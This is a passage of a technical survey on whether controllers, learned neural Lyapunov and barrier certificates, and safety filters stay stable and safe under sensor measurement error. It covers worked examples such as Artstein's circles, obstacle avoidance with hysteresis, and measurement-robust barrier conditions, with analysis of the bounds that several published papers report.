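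Any continuous controller that stabilises the plant with exact readings must push η₂ up towards zero on the negative arm, so its command there is positive. If the true state is 16 units out on the positive arm but the reading is on the negative arm, this positive command makes η̇₂ > η₂³ and the state moves outwards. The arms are closer together further out, so an error of the same size can keep the reading on the wrong arm, and the state goes to infinity within about 0.002 time units. With an error of 0.01, the same thing happens from about 157 units out. No choice of γ can bound the effect of the error, because an arbitrarily small error can send the state to infinity.

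The argument depends on starting states far from the origin. Within 5 units of the origin, the arms are at least about 0.3 apart, so a much smaller error cannot move a reading from one arm to another. Malisoff and Sontag also list classes of plant for which the conjecture, or a version with time-varying controllers, holds.

A controller with memory avoids the problem for Freeman's plant. Sanfelice and Teel's controller uses only the measured distance from the origin, which is wrong by at most |e| regardless of how the spiral winds. It picks a sign for the command and reverses it if the measured distance doubles. If the distance halves, it keeps the sign and stores the new distance for later comparisons. A timer enforces a short wait between switches. This gives practical input-to-state stability, meaning that the ISS bound holds up to an extra constant that the designer can make as small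 as desired. The design does not require a known noise size, but it needs very large commands. In the simulated version, the command is about 181 times the cube of the measured distance, or about 1,450 at a distance of 2.

### Plants that need a discontinuous controller

For some plants, no continuous controller works even with exact readings. A standard example is Artstein's circles:

ẋ₁ = (x₁² − x₂²)u,  ẋ₂ = 2x₁x₂u.

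Each state off the horizontal axis can move only along a circle that touches this axis at the origin, so it must go either clockwise or anticlockwise to get there. A natural controller moves clockwise from the right half and anticlockwise from the left half, so its command jumps at the top of each circle. If the state is slightly left of the top but the sensor places it slightly to the right, the controller moves it back towards the top. Errors that repeatedly place the state on the wrong side can keep it near the top, however small they are.

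In 1999, Yuri Ledyaev and Sontag proved that a controller can stabilise a plant despite small measurement and actuator errors if and only if the plant has a continuously differentiable control Lyapunov function. Their theorem, which *Stability and stabilization* presents, allows the controller to jump and to sample arbitrarily fast. The permitted error may depend on how far from the target the system starts and how close it must end up.

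One direction of the proof is short. At each reading x̂, let the controller choose the command u that makes V fall fastest there, so

∇V(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) < 0.

If ∇V, f and g are continuous, the same command also lowers V at any true state close enough to x̂. The controller may be discontinuous, because this argument uses only the command at a single reading. Conversely, if a controller tolerates small errors, the system also converges when its motion at each instant is any mixture of the motions that nearby readings would cause. A converse Lyapunov theorem provides a differentiable V for such a system.

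Artstein's circles have a continuous control Lyapunov function V, but V has a kink on the vertical axis, where the controller jumps. A command that lowers V on one side of the kink raises it on the other.

Many learned certificates also have kinks, because their networks contain max(0, z) units or absolute values. The result for bounded regions still applies if the plant and the controller are continuous and the closed loop is stable. Under those conditions, a theorem by Kurzweil, which Sanfelice and Teel cite, guarantees that a smooth Lyapunov function exists, even if the learned one is not smooth.

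### Sampling slowly enough

A discontinuous controller can still tolerate small sensor errors if it holds each command for long enough. Suppose a state near the top of one of Artstein's circles moves at speed 1, and the sensor error is at most 0.01. The state is 0.005 to the left of the top, but the reading places it to the right, so the controller moves it to the right. If the controller holds this command for 0.05 seconds, the state ends up 0.045 to the right of the top. Every possible reading now places it on the right, and it continues down that side. If the controller holds the command for only 0.005 seconds, the state is at the top when the next reading arrives, and another wrong reading can send it back to the left.

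Sontag (1999), in *Clocks and Insensitivity to Small Measurement Errors*, proves that by sampling slowly enough, a controller can bring a plant from any bounded set of starting states into any chosen neighbourhood of the target, despite small measurement errors. This holds for every plant that some controller can stabilise, even if that controller has memory or changes with time.

The proof compares two effects over one sampling interval of length τ. If the true state equalled the reading, V would fall by at least Δτ, where Δ > 0 is a guaranteed rate of decrease outside the neighbourhood. The error changes V by at most c|e| at the start of the interval and c|e|e^(ℓτ) at the end, where c and ℓ are Lipschitz constants of V and the plant. For intervals of at most one time unit, V still falls by at least Δτ/2 if

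|e| ≤ τΔ/(4c e^ℓ).

With Δ = 1, c = 5, ℓ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.0018. Sampling twice as fast halves the permitted error. The sampling interval also has an upper limit, because a command held for too long no longer suits the state. *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input-to-State Stabilization* (Malisoff, Rifford and Sontag, 2004) extends the result to control-affine plants with actuator errors of any bounded size, again with sampling that is neither too slow nor too fast.

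### Reaching a target behind an obstacle

An obstacle can force a choice of direction even if the plant is simple. *Stability and stabilization* gives the example of a dog that must pass to the left or right of an obstacle to reach a cat.

A vehicle starts two metres to the left of a pillar at the origin of a plane, and its target is to the right of the pillar. The controller sets the vehicle's velocity directly, so ẋ = u. It moves the vehicle right at one metre per second, and also up at one metre per second if the measured position is above the horizontal axis, or down at the same speed if it is below. With exact readings, the vehicle passes above or below the pillar.

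A one-centimetre error in the vertical reading can make the vehicle hit the pillar. The vehicle starts on the axis, and the sensor reads one centimetre too high until the vehicle is half a centimetre above the axis. The sensor then reads one centimetre too low until the vehicle is half a centimetre below the axis, and the cycle repeats. Each switch makes the vehicle steer back towards the axis, so it stays within half a centimetre of the axis until it reaches the pillar. A more accurate sensor doesn't prevent this, because a smaller error can cause the same collision with a narrower zigzag.

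In *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* (2006), Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues prove a general version. Let M be the boundary between the states from which the vehicle passes above the obstacle and those from which it passes below. For any ε > 0 and any starting state within ε of M, some piecewise-constant measurement error of size at most ε keeps the vehicle within ε of M for as long as it stays in a given bounded region. The theorem covers continuous and discontinuous controllers whose command depends only on the current reading.

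No continuous controller can bring the vehicle to the target from every safe position around a pillar, even with exact readings, just as no smooth certificate can cover all those positions. If a controller could, vehicles starting from a closed loop of positions around the pillar would still form an unbroken loop at every later time. Eventually the whole loop would be close to the target and no longer surround the pillar. In a plane, this can happen only if the loop crosses the pillar at some point, so at least one trajectory would hit it. Malisoff and Sontag cite a theorem by John Milnor that gives this result in any dimension.

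Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues show what happens with a smooth controller. They place a disc of radius 0.035 at (1, 0) and the target at (3, 0). Their function V is half the squared distance to the target plus a barrier term that rises to infinity at the disc, and the controller follows the steepest descent of V. This V has a saddle at about (0.6, 0), where the pull of the target and the push of the barrier cancel. Near the saddle, the sideways motion is approximately

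ẋ₂ = 5(x₂ + e₂).

With exact readings, any small sideways offset grows, so the vehicle soon turns away from the axis and goes round the disc. But if the sensor always reports the vehicle at the correct distance from the axis but on the wrong side, then e₂ = −2x₂ and ẋ₂ = −5x₂, so the offset shrinks and the vehicle settles at the saddle. In simulations without noise, the vehicle reached the target from two starting points. In a simulation from a third starting point, noise designed to stabilise the saddle kept the vehicle there.

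### Switching with memory

The controller needs to store which side of the obstacle the vehicle will pass on. Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues use two overlapping regions, one passing below the obstacle and one above it. Each region has its own Lyapunov function, V₁ or V₂, which rises to infinity at the region's edge. Neither region surrounds the obstacle, so neither function needs a saddle. The controller records the side as a mode q, equal to 1 or 2, and steers the vehicle along the steepest descent of V_q.

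The controller changes mode only when the other mode's function is clearly smaller than the current one, V_q, at the current reading. In the obstacle example, it may switch once V_q is 1.01 times the other function and must switch by the time V_q is 1.1 times as large. After a switch, the same small error can't trigger a switch back, because the ratio would have to pass the threshold in the opposite direction. This is *hysteresis*, which also stops a thermostat from turning a heater on and off continually. In one simulation, a vehicle's planned path ran below the obstacle, but noise of size 0.08 pushed the vehicle into the switching zone. The controller switched once, and the vehicle passed above the obstacle and reached the target.

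The tolerated error depends on the distance between the switching thresholds. In another example, a robot arm must go to either (−1, 0) or (1, 0), and may switch destinations when its squared distance to the current one is 1.3 times its squared distance to the other. On the line between the destinations, the thresholds are about 0.065 either side of the midpoint. Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues take the gap between them, which they estimate at about 0.12, as the noise margin. But an error about half that size can reverse the choice repeatedly if it alternates in sign. This can happen when the arm is at the midpoint and the readings alternate between 0.07 and −0.07. The general theorem guarantees some positive tolerance for each bounded set of starting states and each required accuracy. *Robust Stabilization of Nonlinear Control Systems by Means of Hybrid Feedbacks* (Prieur, 2006) describes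 controllers with memory for other plants, including Artstein's circles.

### One continuous network with one certificate

Most of the learned certificates described so far cover a bounded region with no obstacle inside it, and their controllers are continuous. Freeman's argument does not apply, because it needs starting states arbitrarily far away. The obstacle theorem does not apply either, because nothing divides the region into states that must take different routes. These certificates tolerate some error, as the previous section showed.

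If a single continuous network must steer around a pillar, its certified region cannot surround the pillar. In the plane, the uncertified states must form a gap from the pillar to the region's outer edge, since otherwise the region would contain a closed loop around the pillar. The conditions of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, allow this gap. The dividing set then lies in the gap, outside the certified region, so the obstacle theorem does not contradict the certificate.

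But the gap must be wide enough for the sensor. Suppose the plant is ẋ = u, the edges of the gap are parallel, and V must fall on both edges despite any reading error up to ε. If the edges are at most 2ε apart, the point midway between two facing edge points is within ε of both, so the sensor can report it when the vehicle is on either edge. The controller gives only one command for that reading, and the same command cannot move the vehicle up from the upper edge and down from the lower edge. With a position error of up to 10 centimetres, the gap must therefore be more than 20 centimetres wide, whatever the training method. A certificate trained with exact readings can have a much narrower gap, and it then offers no guarantee near the edges at this error level.

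A vehicle that starts in the gap will not necessarily fail. The theorem proves that a harmful error exists, and that error has to change with the vehicle's position. In the saddle example, a constant sensor offset only moves the dividing line sideways, and a vehicle not exactly on the new line still turns away from it. Noise that is independent of the vehicle's position is unlikely to keep it near the line for long, because any distance from the line grows at a rate of 5 per time unit. An attacker who controls the sensor could produce the harmful sequence deliberately.

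A vehicle can fail to reach the target without colliding. The vehicle at the saddle stops safely in front of the disc, while the vehicle with the jumping controller hits the pillar. A separate barrier condition with enough margin for the sensor error can keep a vehicle safe even where no memoryless controller can guarantee that it reaches the target. To guarantee both safety and arrival from all sides of the pillar, a designer could train one network and certificate for each route and add a stored mode with hysteresis. The proof would then have to cover the switching rule as well as the two networks.

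## Does robustness to disturbances also cover sensor error?

Most learned certificates described as robust allow for disturbances to the plant but assume that the controller reads the state exactly. Such a certificate can still cover some sensor error. A wrong reading affects the plant only by changing the command, which shifts the next state. If the certificate tolerates a shift of that size in every direction, the proof still holds. The amount of sensor error covered depends on how sharply the command changes with the reading and how strongly commands move the plant. For some published certificates, this argument covers no sensor error.

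### Requiring V to fall despite a push

In the Lyapunov–barrier conditions of Wang and colleagues, V must fall by at least η at every step until the system reaches the goal. Their robust version requires this fall for every state near the intended next state:

V(x) − V(y) ≥ η for every y with |y − F(x, π(x))| ≤ δ.

This condition must hold at every x that lies outside the goal and satisfies V(x) ≤ β. V then falls by η at each step even if the disturbance changes between steps, so the original proof that the system stays safe and reaches the goal still applies.

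A flat V makes the robust condition easier to satisfy. If V has Lipschitz constant L_V, a push of size δ raises V by at most L_V δ. Suppose a verifier has proved a decrease of η without pushes. With pushes, the decrease is still at least η − L_V δ, which is positive if

δ < η/L_V.

Multiplying V by a constant doesn't help, because it changes η and L_V by the same factor.

Wang and colleagues compare three ways to train for this condition:

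- The adversarial loss uses projected gradient descent to look for the point y in the δ-ball where V is highest, then penalises V if it doesn't fall enough at that point. The search can miss the worst point.
- The Lipschitz neighbourhood loss adds L_V δ to the required decrease. If the loss is zero, the robust condition holds at every sampled state, but not necessarily between the samples.
- The global Lipschitz penalty keeps the product of the spectral norms of V's layers below a limit τ. A verifier then proves the ordinary decrease throughout the region, and the inequality above gives the tolerated push.

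They tested these methods on the pendulum and on a docking task in which a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaches another. Its thrusters supply up to one newton along each of two axes, and its state has two positions and two velocities. After training, they used the neural network verifier Marabou to find the largest δ for which the robust condition holds, measuring δ by the largest coordinate of the push.

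| Training | Pendulum, main result | Pendulum, mean of five runs | Docking, main result | Docking, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 |
| Global penalty | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |
| Neighbourhood loss | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 |

Wang and colleagues report that robust training improved the certified bound by "up to 4.6 times", which is the relative increase from 0.0015 to 0.0084 on the pendulum. But 0.0015 was an unusually poor result for ordinary training. Averaged over five runs, the bound rises from 0.0042 to 0.0072 with the global penalty, a factor of only about 1.7.

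They also report success rates up to 2.4 times as high. In the docking task, a simulated adversary chose pushes of up to 0.03 to raise V as much as possible. The ordinary controller reached the goal safely in 41 per cent of simulations, and the controllers trained with either Lipschitz method did so in all of them. The proofs don't cover this comparison because the pushes are larger than any certified bound. With random pushes of up to 0.05, every controller succeeded in every run.

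The inequality δ < η/L_V is much stricter than the direct check. For the pendulum, η was 0.005 and the Lipschitz bound τ was 3. Measuring pushes by their largest coordinate multiplies that bound by √2, so L_V is at most about 4.2 and the inequality guarantees robustness only up to δ ≈ 0.0012. Marabou proved a bound seven times as large. The experiments also set V to −10 throughout the goal and to 1.2 throughout the unsafe set, so V jumps at the edges of these sets, where the network's Lipschitz constant doesn't limit it. The bounds in the table come from checking the robust condition itself, so they don't depend on the inequality.

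### Converting a push into a sensor error

Wang and colleagues leave errors in the controller's observations to future work, but their condition already covers some of them. As shown earlier, a reading error of at most ε shifts the next state by at most L_u L_π ε, where L_π is the controller's Lipschitz constant and L_u the largest shift per unit of command. The actual next state therefore lies within δ of the intended one whenever

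ε ≤ δ/(L_u L_π).

The robust condition covers every state in that ball, so the same proof applies without retraining or further verification. If a real disturbance of size p also acts on the system, it adds to the effect of the sensor error, so p + L_u L_π ε must not exceed δ.

A steep controller can tolerate much less sensor error than a gentle one, even if both tolerate the same disturbances to the state. One example is the one-state plant x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u, with V(x) = |x| and the goal |x| < 0.5. The controller u = −3x gives x⁺ = 0.8x, and u = −19x gives x⁺ = −0.8x. Under either controller, V falls by at least 0.1 at every step outside the goal, so both tolerate any disturbance smaller than 0.1 added to the state. But the gentle controller tolerates sensor errors up to 0.1/(0.1 × 3) ≈ 0.33, and the steep one only up to 0.1/(0.1 × 19) ≈ 0.053. This limit is exact for the steep controller.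 An error of 0.06 that changes sign at every step can keep the state at a distance of 0.57 from zero, outside the goal.

None of the three training methods discourages this, because they limit the steepness of V but not of the controller. In Wang and colleagues' pendulum model, one unit of torque changes the angular velocity by 8 radians per second in a single time step, so L_u = 8. The best certified push, 0.0084, therefore covers a sensor error of about 0.001/L_π. If the controller has L_π = 0.3, as u = −0.2θ − 0.1ω does, the permitted error is 0.0035. If the controller switches from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other over a 0.1-radian change in the angle reading, its slope there is 20 and the permitted error is at most 0.00005 radians, or about 0.003 degrees.

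The docking task tolerates much larger sensor errors because the thrusters are weak. One newton acting for one second changes the spacecraft's velocity by only 1/12 metre per second. The certified push of 0.0172 therefore covers a sensor error of about 0.2/L_π, roughly 200 times the error covered for an equally steep pendulum controller.

### Where the disturbance enters

The conversion works for these certificates because the push can have any direction. Other robust certificates allow a disturbance only in certain parts of the plant's equations. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, the plant is

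ẋ = f(x, π(x)) + Gd,

where the matrix G determines which equations the disturbance d enters, and the size of d has a known bound d̄(x). The controller reads x exactly. Training and verification require

∇V·f(x, π(x)) + |∇V G| d̄(x) ≤ −ω(x)

outside a small ball around the target, with ω(x) > 0 there. The second term is the fastest rise in V that the disturbance can cause. The certificate proves that trajectories stay in the certified region and end up near the target. For the pendulum, this region filled 72 to 75 per cent of the box, compared with 23 per cent for LQR and 29 per cent for the method of Chang and colleagues.

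Both networks have Lipschitz bounds built into their layers, so the controller's bound L_π is known. A sensor error of size at most ε changes the command by at most L_π ε. If d enters at the same place as the command, this change acts exactly like a disturbance of that size. The certificate therefore covers sensor errors up to d̄/L_π, where d̄ is the largest disturbance it allows. The table gives this limit for the six plants in the paper, assuming there is no other disturbance.

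| Plant | Disturbance allowed | Controller's Lipschitz bound | Sensor error covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | torque of 0.1 | 38 | 0.0026 |
| Path-following vehicle | turning rate of 0.1 | 3 | 0.033 |
| Third-order test system | 0.1, added to the command | 12.5 | 0.008 |
| Cart and pole | force of about 0.02 | 84 | 0.00025 |
| Planar quadrotor | horizontal acceleration of 0.003 | 24 | none |
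| Robot arm with eight states | vertical force of 0.025 at the tip | 3 | none |

The pendulum and the vehicle have the same numerical allowance, but the vehicle tolerates nearly 13 times as much sensor error because its controller responds less strongly to changes in the measurements. The cart and pole has a small allowance and a controller that responds strongly, so it tolerates an error of only a quarter of a millimetre in its position reading.

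The quadrotor certificate's robustness to disturbances doesn't cover any sensor error, even though its controller is less steep than the pendulum's. The certificate allows only a sideways wind, but a wrong reading changes the thrust of the two propellers, which also affects the vertical acceleration and the rotation. The arm has the same problem because its certificate allows only a vertical force, while a wrong reading changes the commands to all four joints. Both controllers probably tolerate some sensor error in practice, but these certificates give no bound on how much.

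The paper sets each controller's Lipschitz bound at or slightly above the steepness of an LQR controller, so the network can respond strongly enough. It acknowledges that steep controllers are sensitive to measurement noise and suggests passing the readings through a filter or state estimator. The certificate doesn't include a filter's memory and delay.

If a controller has memory, robustness to disturbances does not carry over to sensor error, even when the disturbance is added to the controller's output. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) add a disturbance torque of up to 0.075 newton-metres to the output of a pendulum's motor. Their recurrent network controller reads the angle and velocity exactly and stores two numbers between time steps. A wrong reading would change the current torque,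 which the certificate allows for. It would also corrupt the stored numbers, which affect later commands, and the certificate allows no disturbance in those numbers.

Junnarkar and colleagues prove two properties for the disturbance torque. The system never leaves a sublevel set of V, and at each step

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ γ²|d|² − |z|²,

where z is the pendulum's angle and velocity and γ = 100. V may rise, but the disturbance limits the total rise. This limit is weak for a persistent disturbance. With a constant torque of 0.075, it allows the root-mean-square size of z to be as large as 7.5. For this kind of disturbance, the invariant set is therefore the more useful guarantee.

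The certified region was 78 times as large as the one found by a convex-optimisation method. Most of this gain came from the verifier, α,β-CROWN, which certified a region for the original controller and V that was 51 times as large as the baseline. Training both networks enlarged it by a further factor of 1.5.

*Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (Basu, Dey and Jagtap, 2025) compares two copies of the same system that start in different states and receive different inputs. The learned function V(x, x′) proves that the distance between the copies shrinks to within a bound that depends on the difference between the inputs. The perturbation is therefore an external input to the plant, such as a motor's voltage. The paper trains no controller and assumes exact samples of the state. The method could cover sensor error if it were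 applied to the closed loop F(x, π(x + e)), with e as the external input, but the paper doesn't try this.

Basu and colleagues' proof for their DC motor also has a numerical problem. The proof checks a grid of samples and needs a Lipschitz constant for the plant, which they estimated from data as 0.048. But in their published motor equations, the next value of the current includes 0.9 times the present value, so the constant is at least 0.9. With a constant of 0.9, their sample spacing requires a margin of about 0.011, slightly more than the published 0.01.

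### Checking the sensor error directly

A verifier can avoid the conversion by treating e as another variable. For a discrete-time Lyapunov function, choose an inner level c below the outer level ρ. The direct condition is that, for every x in the box B with c ≤ V(x) < ρ and every e with |e| ≤ ε,

V(F(x, π(x + e))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and F(x, π(x + e)) ∈ B.

From states in B with V(x) < c, the next state must also be in B and have V < c for every permitted e. Every trajectory in the region then enters the set V < c and stays there. This inner set needs a separate condition in the query because, near the target, a fixed sensor error can prevent V from decreasing.

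In the one-state verification example, the plant was x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with V(x) = |x|, and the controller applied u = −2x up to a limit of one unit. With exact readings, one split at x = 0.5 was enough to prove that V falls for every x from 0.1 to 0.9. If the reading is instead x + e, with |e| ≤ 0.005, the hidden unit becomes h = max(0, 2(x + e) − 1) and the next state is x⁺ = −0.8x − 2e + h.

On the left half, h ≥ 0 and the linear bounds show that x⁺ stays negative, so |x⁺| ≤ 0.8x + 0.01. The change in V is then at most 0.01 − 0.2x, which is no more than −0.01. On the right half, h ≥ 2(x + e) − 1. The error cancels, so x⁺ ≥ 1.2x − 1. The change in V is again at most 0.8 − 1.8x, which is no more than −0.1. The same split therefore proves the result for every permitted error without dividing the range of e.

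In this example, the conversion would have been as good as a direct check. The smallest decrease is 0.02 and L_u L_π = 2, so the conversion covers errors below 0.01, which is the true limit. The two match because the smallest decrease occurs at x = 0.1, where the motor is below full output. For states from 0.6 to 0.9, the conversion gives 0.16, but the true limit is 0.54 because most reading errors leave the motor at full output. A direct check can prove the 0.54 limit.

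Existing verifiers can handle this query. Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN accepts any expression built from operations it supports, over a box of inputs. The user would make the sensor error e an additional input, pass x + e to the controller, and keep x in the plant and V. Junnarkar and colleagues already treat their disturbance torque as an additional input, in the final verification and in the search for counterexamples during training.

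### The cost of the extra inputs

If every coordinate of the reading can be wrong, the number of inputs doubles. Worst-case estimates for branch-and-bound grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but the error usually has a much smaller range than the state. Suppose verification with exact readings needs boxes 0.02 wide in each coordinate. An error of up to 0.005 has a range of 0.01, so one interval may cover it without further splitting. An error of up to 0.05 has a range of 0.1 and may need five intervals per coordinate, which would multiply the number of boxes by 25 for a plant with two states and by 15,625 for one with six. A steep controller may need even narrower intervals.

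Published run times give a more pessimistic estimate. The verifier in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* checked the decrease condition in about 0.7 seconds for the pendulum, 13 seconds for the cart and pole, 8 minutes for the six-state quadrotor and 9.5 hours for the eight-state arm. If each error coordinate adds as much time as a state, the pendulum with sensor error would take about 13 seconds and the cart and pole about 9.5 hours. The quadrotor would have 12 inputs and take about five years if each two inputs beyond eight multiplied the time by 68, as going from six to eight states did. This estimate is rough because the plants differ and error ranges are narrow, and it assumes that every reading is uncertain. If only the quadrotor's two position readings can be wrong, the query has eight inputs.

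No published study appears to verify this condition for a jointly trained controller and certificate with an arbitrary bounded error e. Shi and colleagues verify a related condition in which an observer's estimation error is part of the state, but that error follows the observer's equations and cannot take a new arbitrary value at every step.

The closest direct check concerns a fixed controller. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, study the closed loop

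ẋ = f(x, π(x + e), d),

where an adversary chooses both the reading error e and the disturbance d. They compute a function S(x, t), which is the smallest clearance from the failure states that the adversary can force between time t and a final time T. If S is positive at the starting state, the system is safe until T. S solves a differential equation that contains, at each state, the minimum of ∇S·f(x, π(x + e), d) over all permitted errors and disturbances.

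For a simple controller, the minimum can be computed exactly. For a neural network, a verifier bounds the commands the controller could give for any reading near x, and the calculation assumes the worst command within those bounds. This may underestimate the safe region, but it never counts an unsafe state as safe. Solvers normally store S on a grid of states, so the computation they need also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but sensor error adds no dimensions to the grid.

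Lin and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft that taxis using camera images and to a rover with a neural network controller. They also propose choosing a controller's settings by computing the safe region for each candidate and keeping the best. This links design and verification, but it doesn't train S and the controller together. It also proves safety only up to time T and doesn't prove stability.

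### Noise in the training data

Some papers account for measurement noise only in the data used to build the plant model. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) assume that the plant has the form ẋ = AZ(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions and A is an unknown matrix. They estimate A from recorded states, commands and rates of change. In their robust version, bounded noise corrupts the recorded rates of change, which means that many matrices fit the data. They require V to decrease for all of them.

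Hu and colleagues describe the training and verification that follow as "insulated from physical measurement noise". Only the matrix A remains uncertain, and the finished controller still takes the exact state as input.

The two kinds of noise also have different effects near the target. An error in A produces a motion error proportional to Z(x, π(x)), which must vanish at the target for their condition to hold, so the system can converge to the target despite an imperfect model. For example, suppose noisy data show only that a in the plant ẋ = ax + u lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The controller u = −3x brings x to zero for every such a. In the earlier example, however, a constant sensor offset kept the same controller from bringing x to zero even though a was exactly 1.

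## How can a barrier condition allow for a known error bound, and can it be learned?

A safety filter that enforces the barrier condition at the sensor reading x̂ with no margin can let a machine leave its safe set when the reading is slightly wrong. If the designer knows that the reading is off by at most ε, the filter can enforce a stricter condition at x̂ that implies the ordinary condition at every state within ε of x̂.

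### The measurement-robust condition

For a state x and a command u, let

c(x, u) = ∇h(x)·f(x) + α(h(x)) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u.

The ordinary barrier condition is c(x, u) ≥ 0. The term ∇h·f is the drift term, which is the effect of the plant's own motion on h, and the term with u is the control term. Let L_f, L_α and L_g be Lipschitz constants of ∇h·f, α(h) and ∇h·g. Between the reading and the true state, ∇h·f can change by at most L_f ε and α(h) by at most L_α ε. The control term can change by L_g ε|u|, because the command multiplies ∇h·g. Therefore

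c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − ε(L_f + L_α + L_g|u|).

Dean and colleagues require the filter to keep the right-hand side at or above zero. They call h a *measurement-robust control barrier function* if, at every reading that a safe state can produce, some command makes the right-hand side positive. They prove that a Lipschitz continuous controller keeps the system in the safe set if it holds the right-hand side at or above zero.

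The earlier example of a failing filter had the plant ẋ = x + u, the safe set |x| ≤ 1, h = 1 − x² and α(h) = 2h. With a sensor that read 0.1 too low, the state settled at 1.15. In this example the drift term is −2x², α(h) is 2 − 2x² and the control term is −2xu. If ε = 0.1, a safe state can produce readings up to 1.1, and for |x| ≤ 1.1 the constants are L_f = L_α = 4.4 and L_g = 2. The new condition is

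2 − 4x̂² − 2x̂u − 0.88 − 0.2|u| ≥ 0.

At x = 1 and x̂ = 0.9, the new filter applies u ≈ −1.33 instead of −0.69, so the state moves inwards and settles at 0.84. When the sensor is right, the margin makes the filter stop the state at 0.70, although everything up to 1 is safe.

The penalty on |u| changes the type of optimisation problem. With a single motor, the condition amounts to two linear constraints, one for each sign of u, and the filter remains a quadratic program. With several motors, |u| is the length of a vector, such as √(u₁² + u₂²), and no finite set of linear constraints describes it exactly. The condition then requires the length of one linear expression in u to be at most the value of another, which is a second-order cone constraint. Dean and colleagues also convert the quadratic objective, minimising t − u_nom·u, where t is a new variable that satisfies |u|² ≤ 2t. The result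 is a *second-order cone program*, which is still convex, so standard solvers can find its optimum reliably.

### Valid barrier functions that fail the stricter condition

A valid barrier function may have no measurement-robust version. Suppose that in the example ε = 0.2 and the reading is x̂ = 0.2. The constants L_f and L_α each rise to 4.8, because readings can reach 1.2. A command of size |u| raises the control term by at most 0.4|u|, but its penalty is also 0.4|u|, so no command helps. The other two terms add up to 1.84, which is less than their penalty of 0.2 × 9.6 = 1.92. The condition therefore fails for every command, even though the reading is near the middle of the safe set and the machine is in no danger.

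In general, and without limits on the command, the condition can be met at x̂ if

ε < max( |∇h·g|/L_g, (∇h·f + α(h))/(L_f + L_α) ),

with the functions evaluated at x̂. Either the command must have a strong enough effect on h, or the plant must be safe enough without it. The example reaches its limit at ε ≈ 0.19. A steeper linear α raises the limit, but never beyond 1/3. Yet the controller u = −3x keeps this plant safe for errors up to 2/3, so the failure comes from the Lipschitz bounds rather than from the plant.

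Dean and colleagues also use the limit to decide where a learned sensor needs more training data. They restate it for true states, which halves both fractions because the reading can be ε away from the true state. They assume that the estimator's error at a state is at most Lr + σ/√N, where N is the number of training examples within a distance r, L describes how smoothly the images change with the state, and σ depends on the noise in the labels. With L = 1, r = 0.05 and σ = 1, a state with an error limit of 0.15 needs more than 100 examples within that distance, and a state with a limit of 0.10 needs more than 400.

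The measurement-robust filter and an ordinary filter were tested on a simulated Segway, with barrier functions that limit its pitch angle and pitch rate. In the first test, the pitch reading was always 0.2 too low. In the second, a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated position and pitch from a camera, and the measurement-robust filter used ε = 0.2. In both tests, the Segway left the safe set under the ordinary filter but stayed inside it under the measurement-robust filter.

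Each comparison shows one trajectory per filter, and the theorem does not fully cover these runs. Dean and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants from slopes between neighbouring grid points, which can miss steeper slopes between them. In the camera test, the largest error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly more than the filter allowed for. Dean and colleagues also note that practical versions of the filter often permit a small, heavily penalised violation of the condition so that the program always has a solution. A filter no longer guarantees safety when it uses this allowance.

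### A margin that does not need the error bound

Nanayakkara and colleagues choose the margin differently. Their *robust control barrier function* requires

c(x̂, u) ≥ γ₁|∇h·g| + γ₂|∇h·g|²

for two positive constants that the designer picks. Where ∇h·g is zero, the added terms vanish. So if the command has no limits, every ordinary barrier function is also a robust one. The filter remains a quadratic program with a closed-form solution.

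A wrong reading acts like an actuator error d, which lowers ḣ by at most |∇h·g||d|. The γ₁ term offsets this decrease whenever |d| ≤ γ₁. If |d| is larger, the γ₂ term limits the remaining shortfall to (|d| − γ₁)²/(4γ₂), and the system stays in a slightly larger set than the original, whose size follows from this bound.

In the running example with γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2, a sensor that reads 0.1 too low makes the state settle at 0.91, which is safe. If it reads 0.2 too low, the state settles at 1.05. The same filter handles both cases, but the designer must know ε to tell whether the guarantee covers the original set or only the larger one.

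This gradual loss of safety is an advantage over the measurement-robust condition, which gives no guarantee once the error exceeds its bound. Nanayakkara and colleagues compared the two on another one-state plant, with the state starting slightly outside the safe set. Beyond a certain error, the state grew without limit under the measurement-robust filter but stayed bounded under theirs. But their filter can be far too conservative. In their corridor simulation with γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and an error of only 0.1, the robot stayed close to the middle instead of following its path.

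In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) adjust the two constants while the robot drives. At each step, the program samples possible states around the estimate, computes the filter's command for each, and measures how much the commands differ. It then chooses the constants that make the enlarged set as small as possible. The samples can miss the largest difference, so the measured value only approximates the one in the theorem.

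### One command for every possible state

Both methods evaluate the barrier condition at the estimate and add a margin, so they are called point-based. A set-based filter instead looks for one command that satisfies the ordinary condition at every state the reading allows:

c(s, u) ≥ 0 for every s with |s − x̂| ≤ ε.

This avoids Lipschitz constants but imposes infinitely many constraints. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) reformulates them as a problem a computer can solve. It also explains that the usual shortcut from robust optimisation is too cautious because it takes the worst values of ∇h·f + α(h) and ∇h·g separately, although both depend on the same unknown state.

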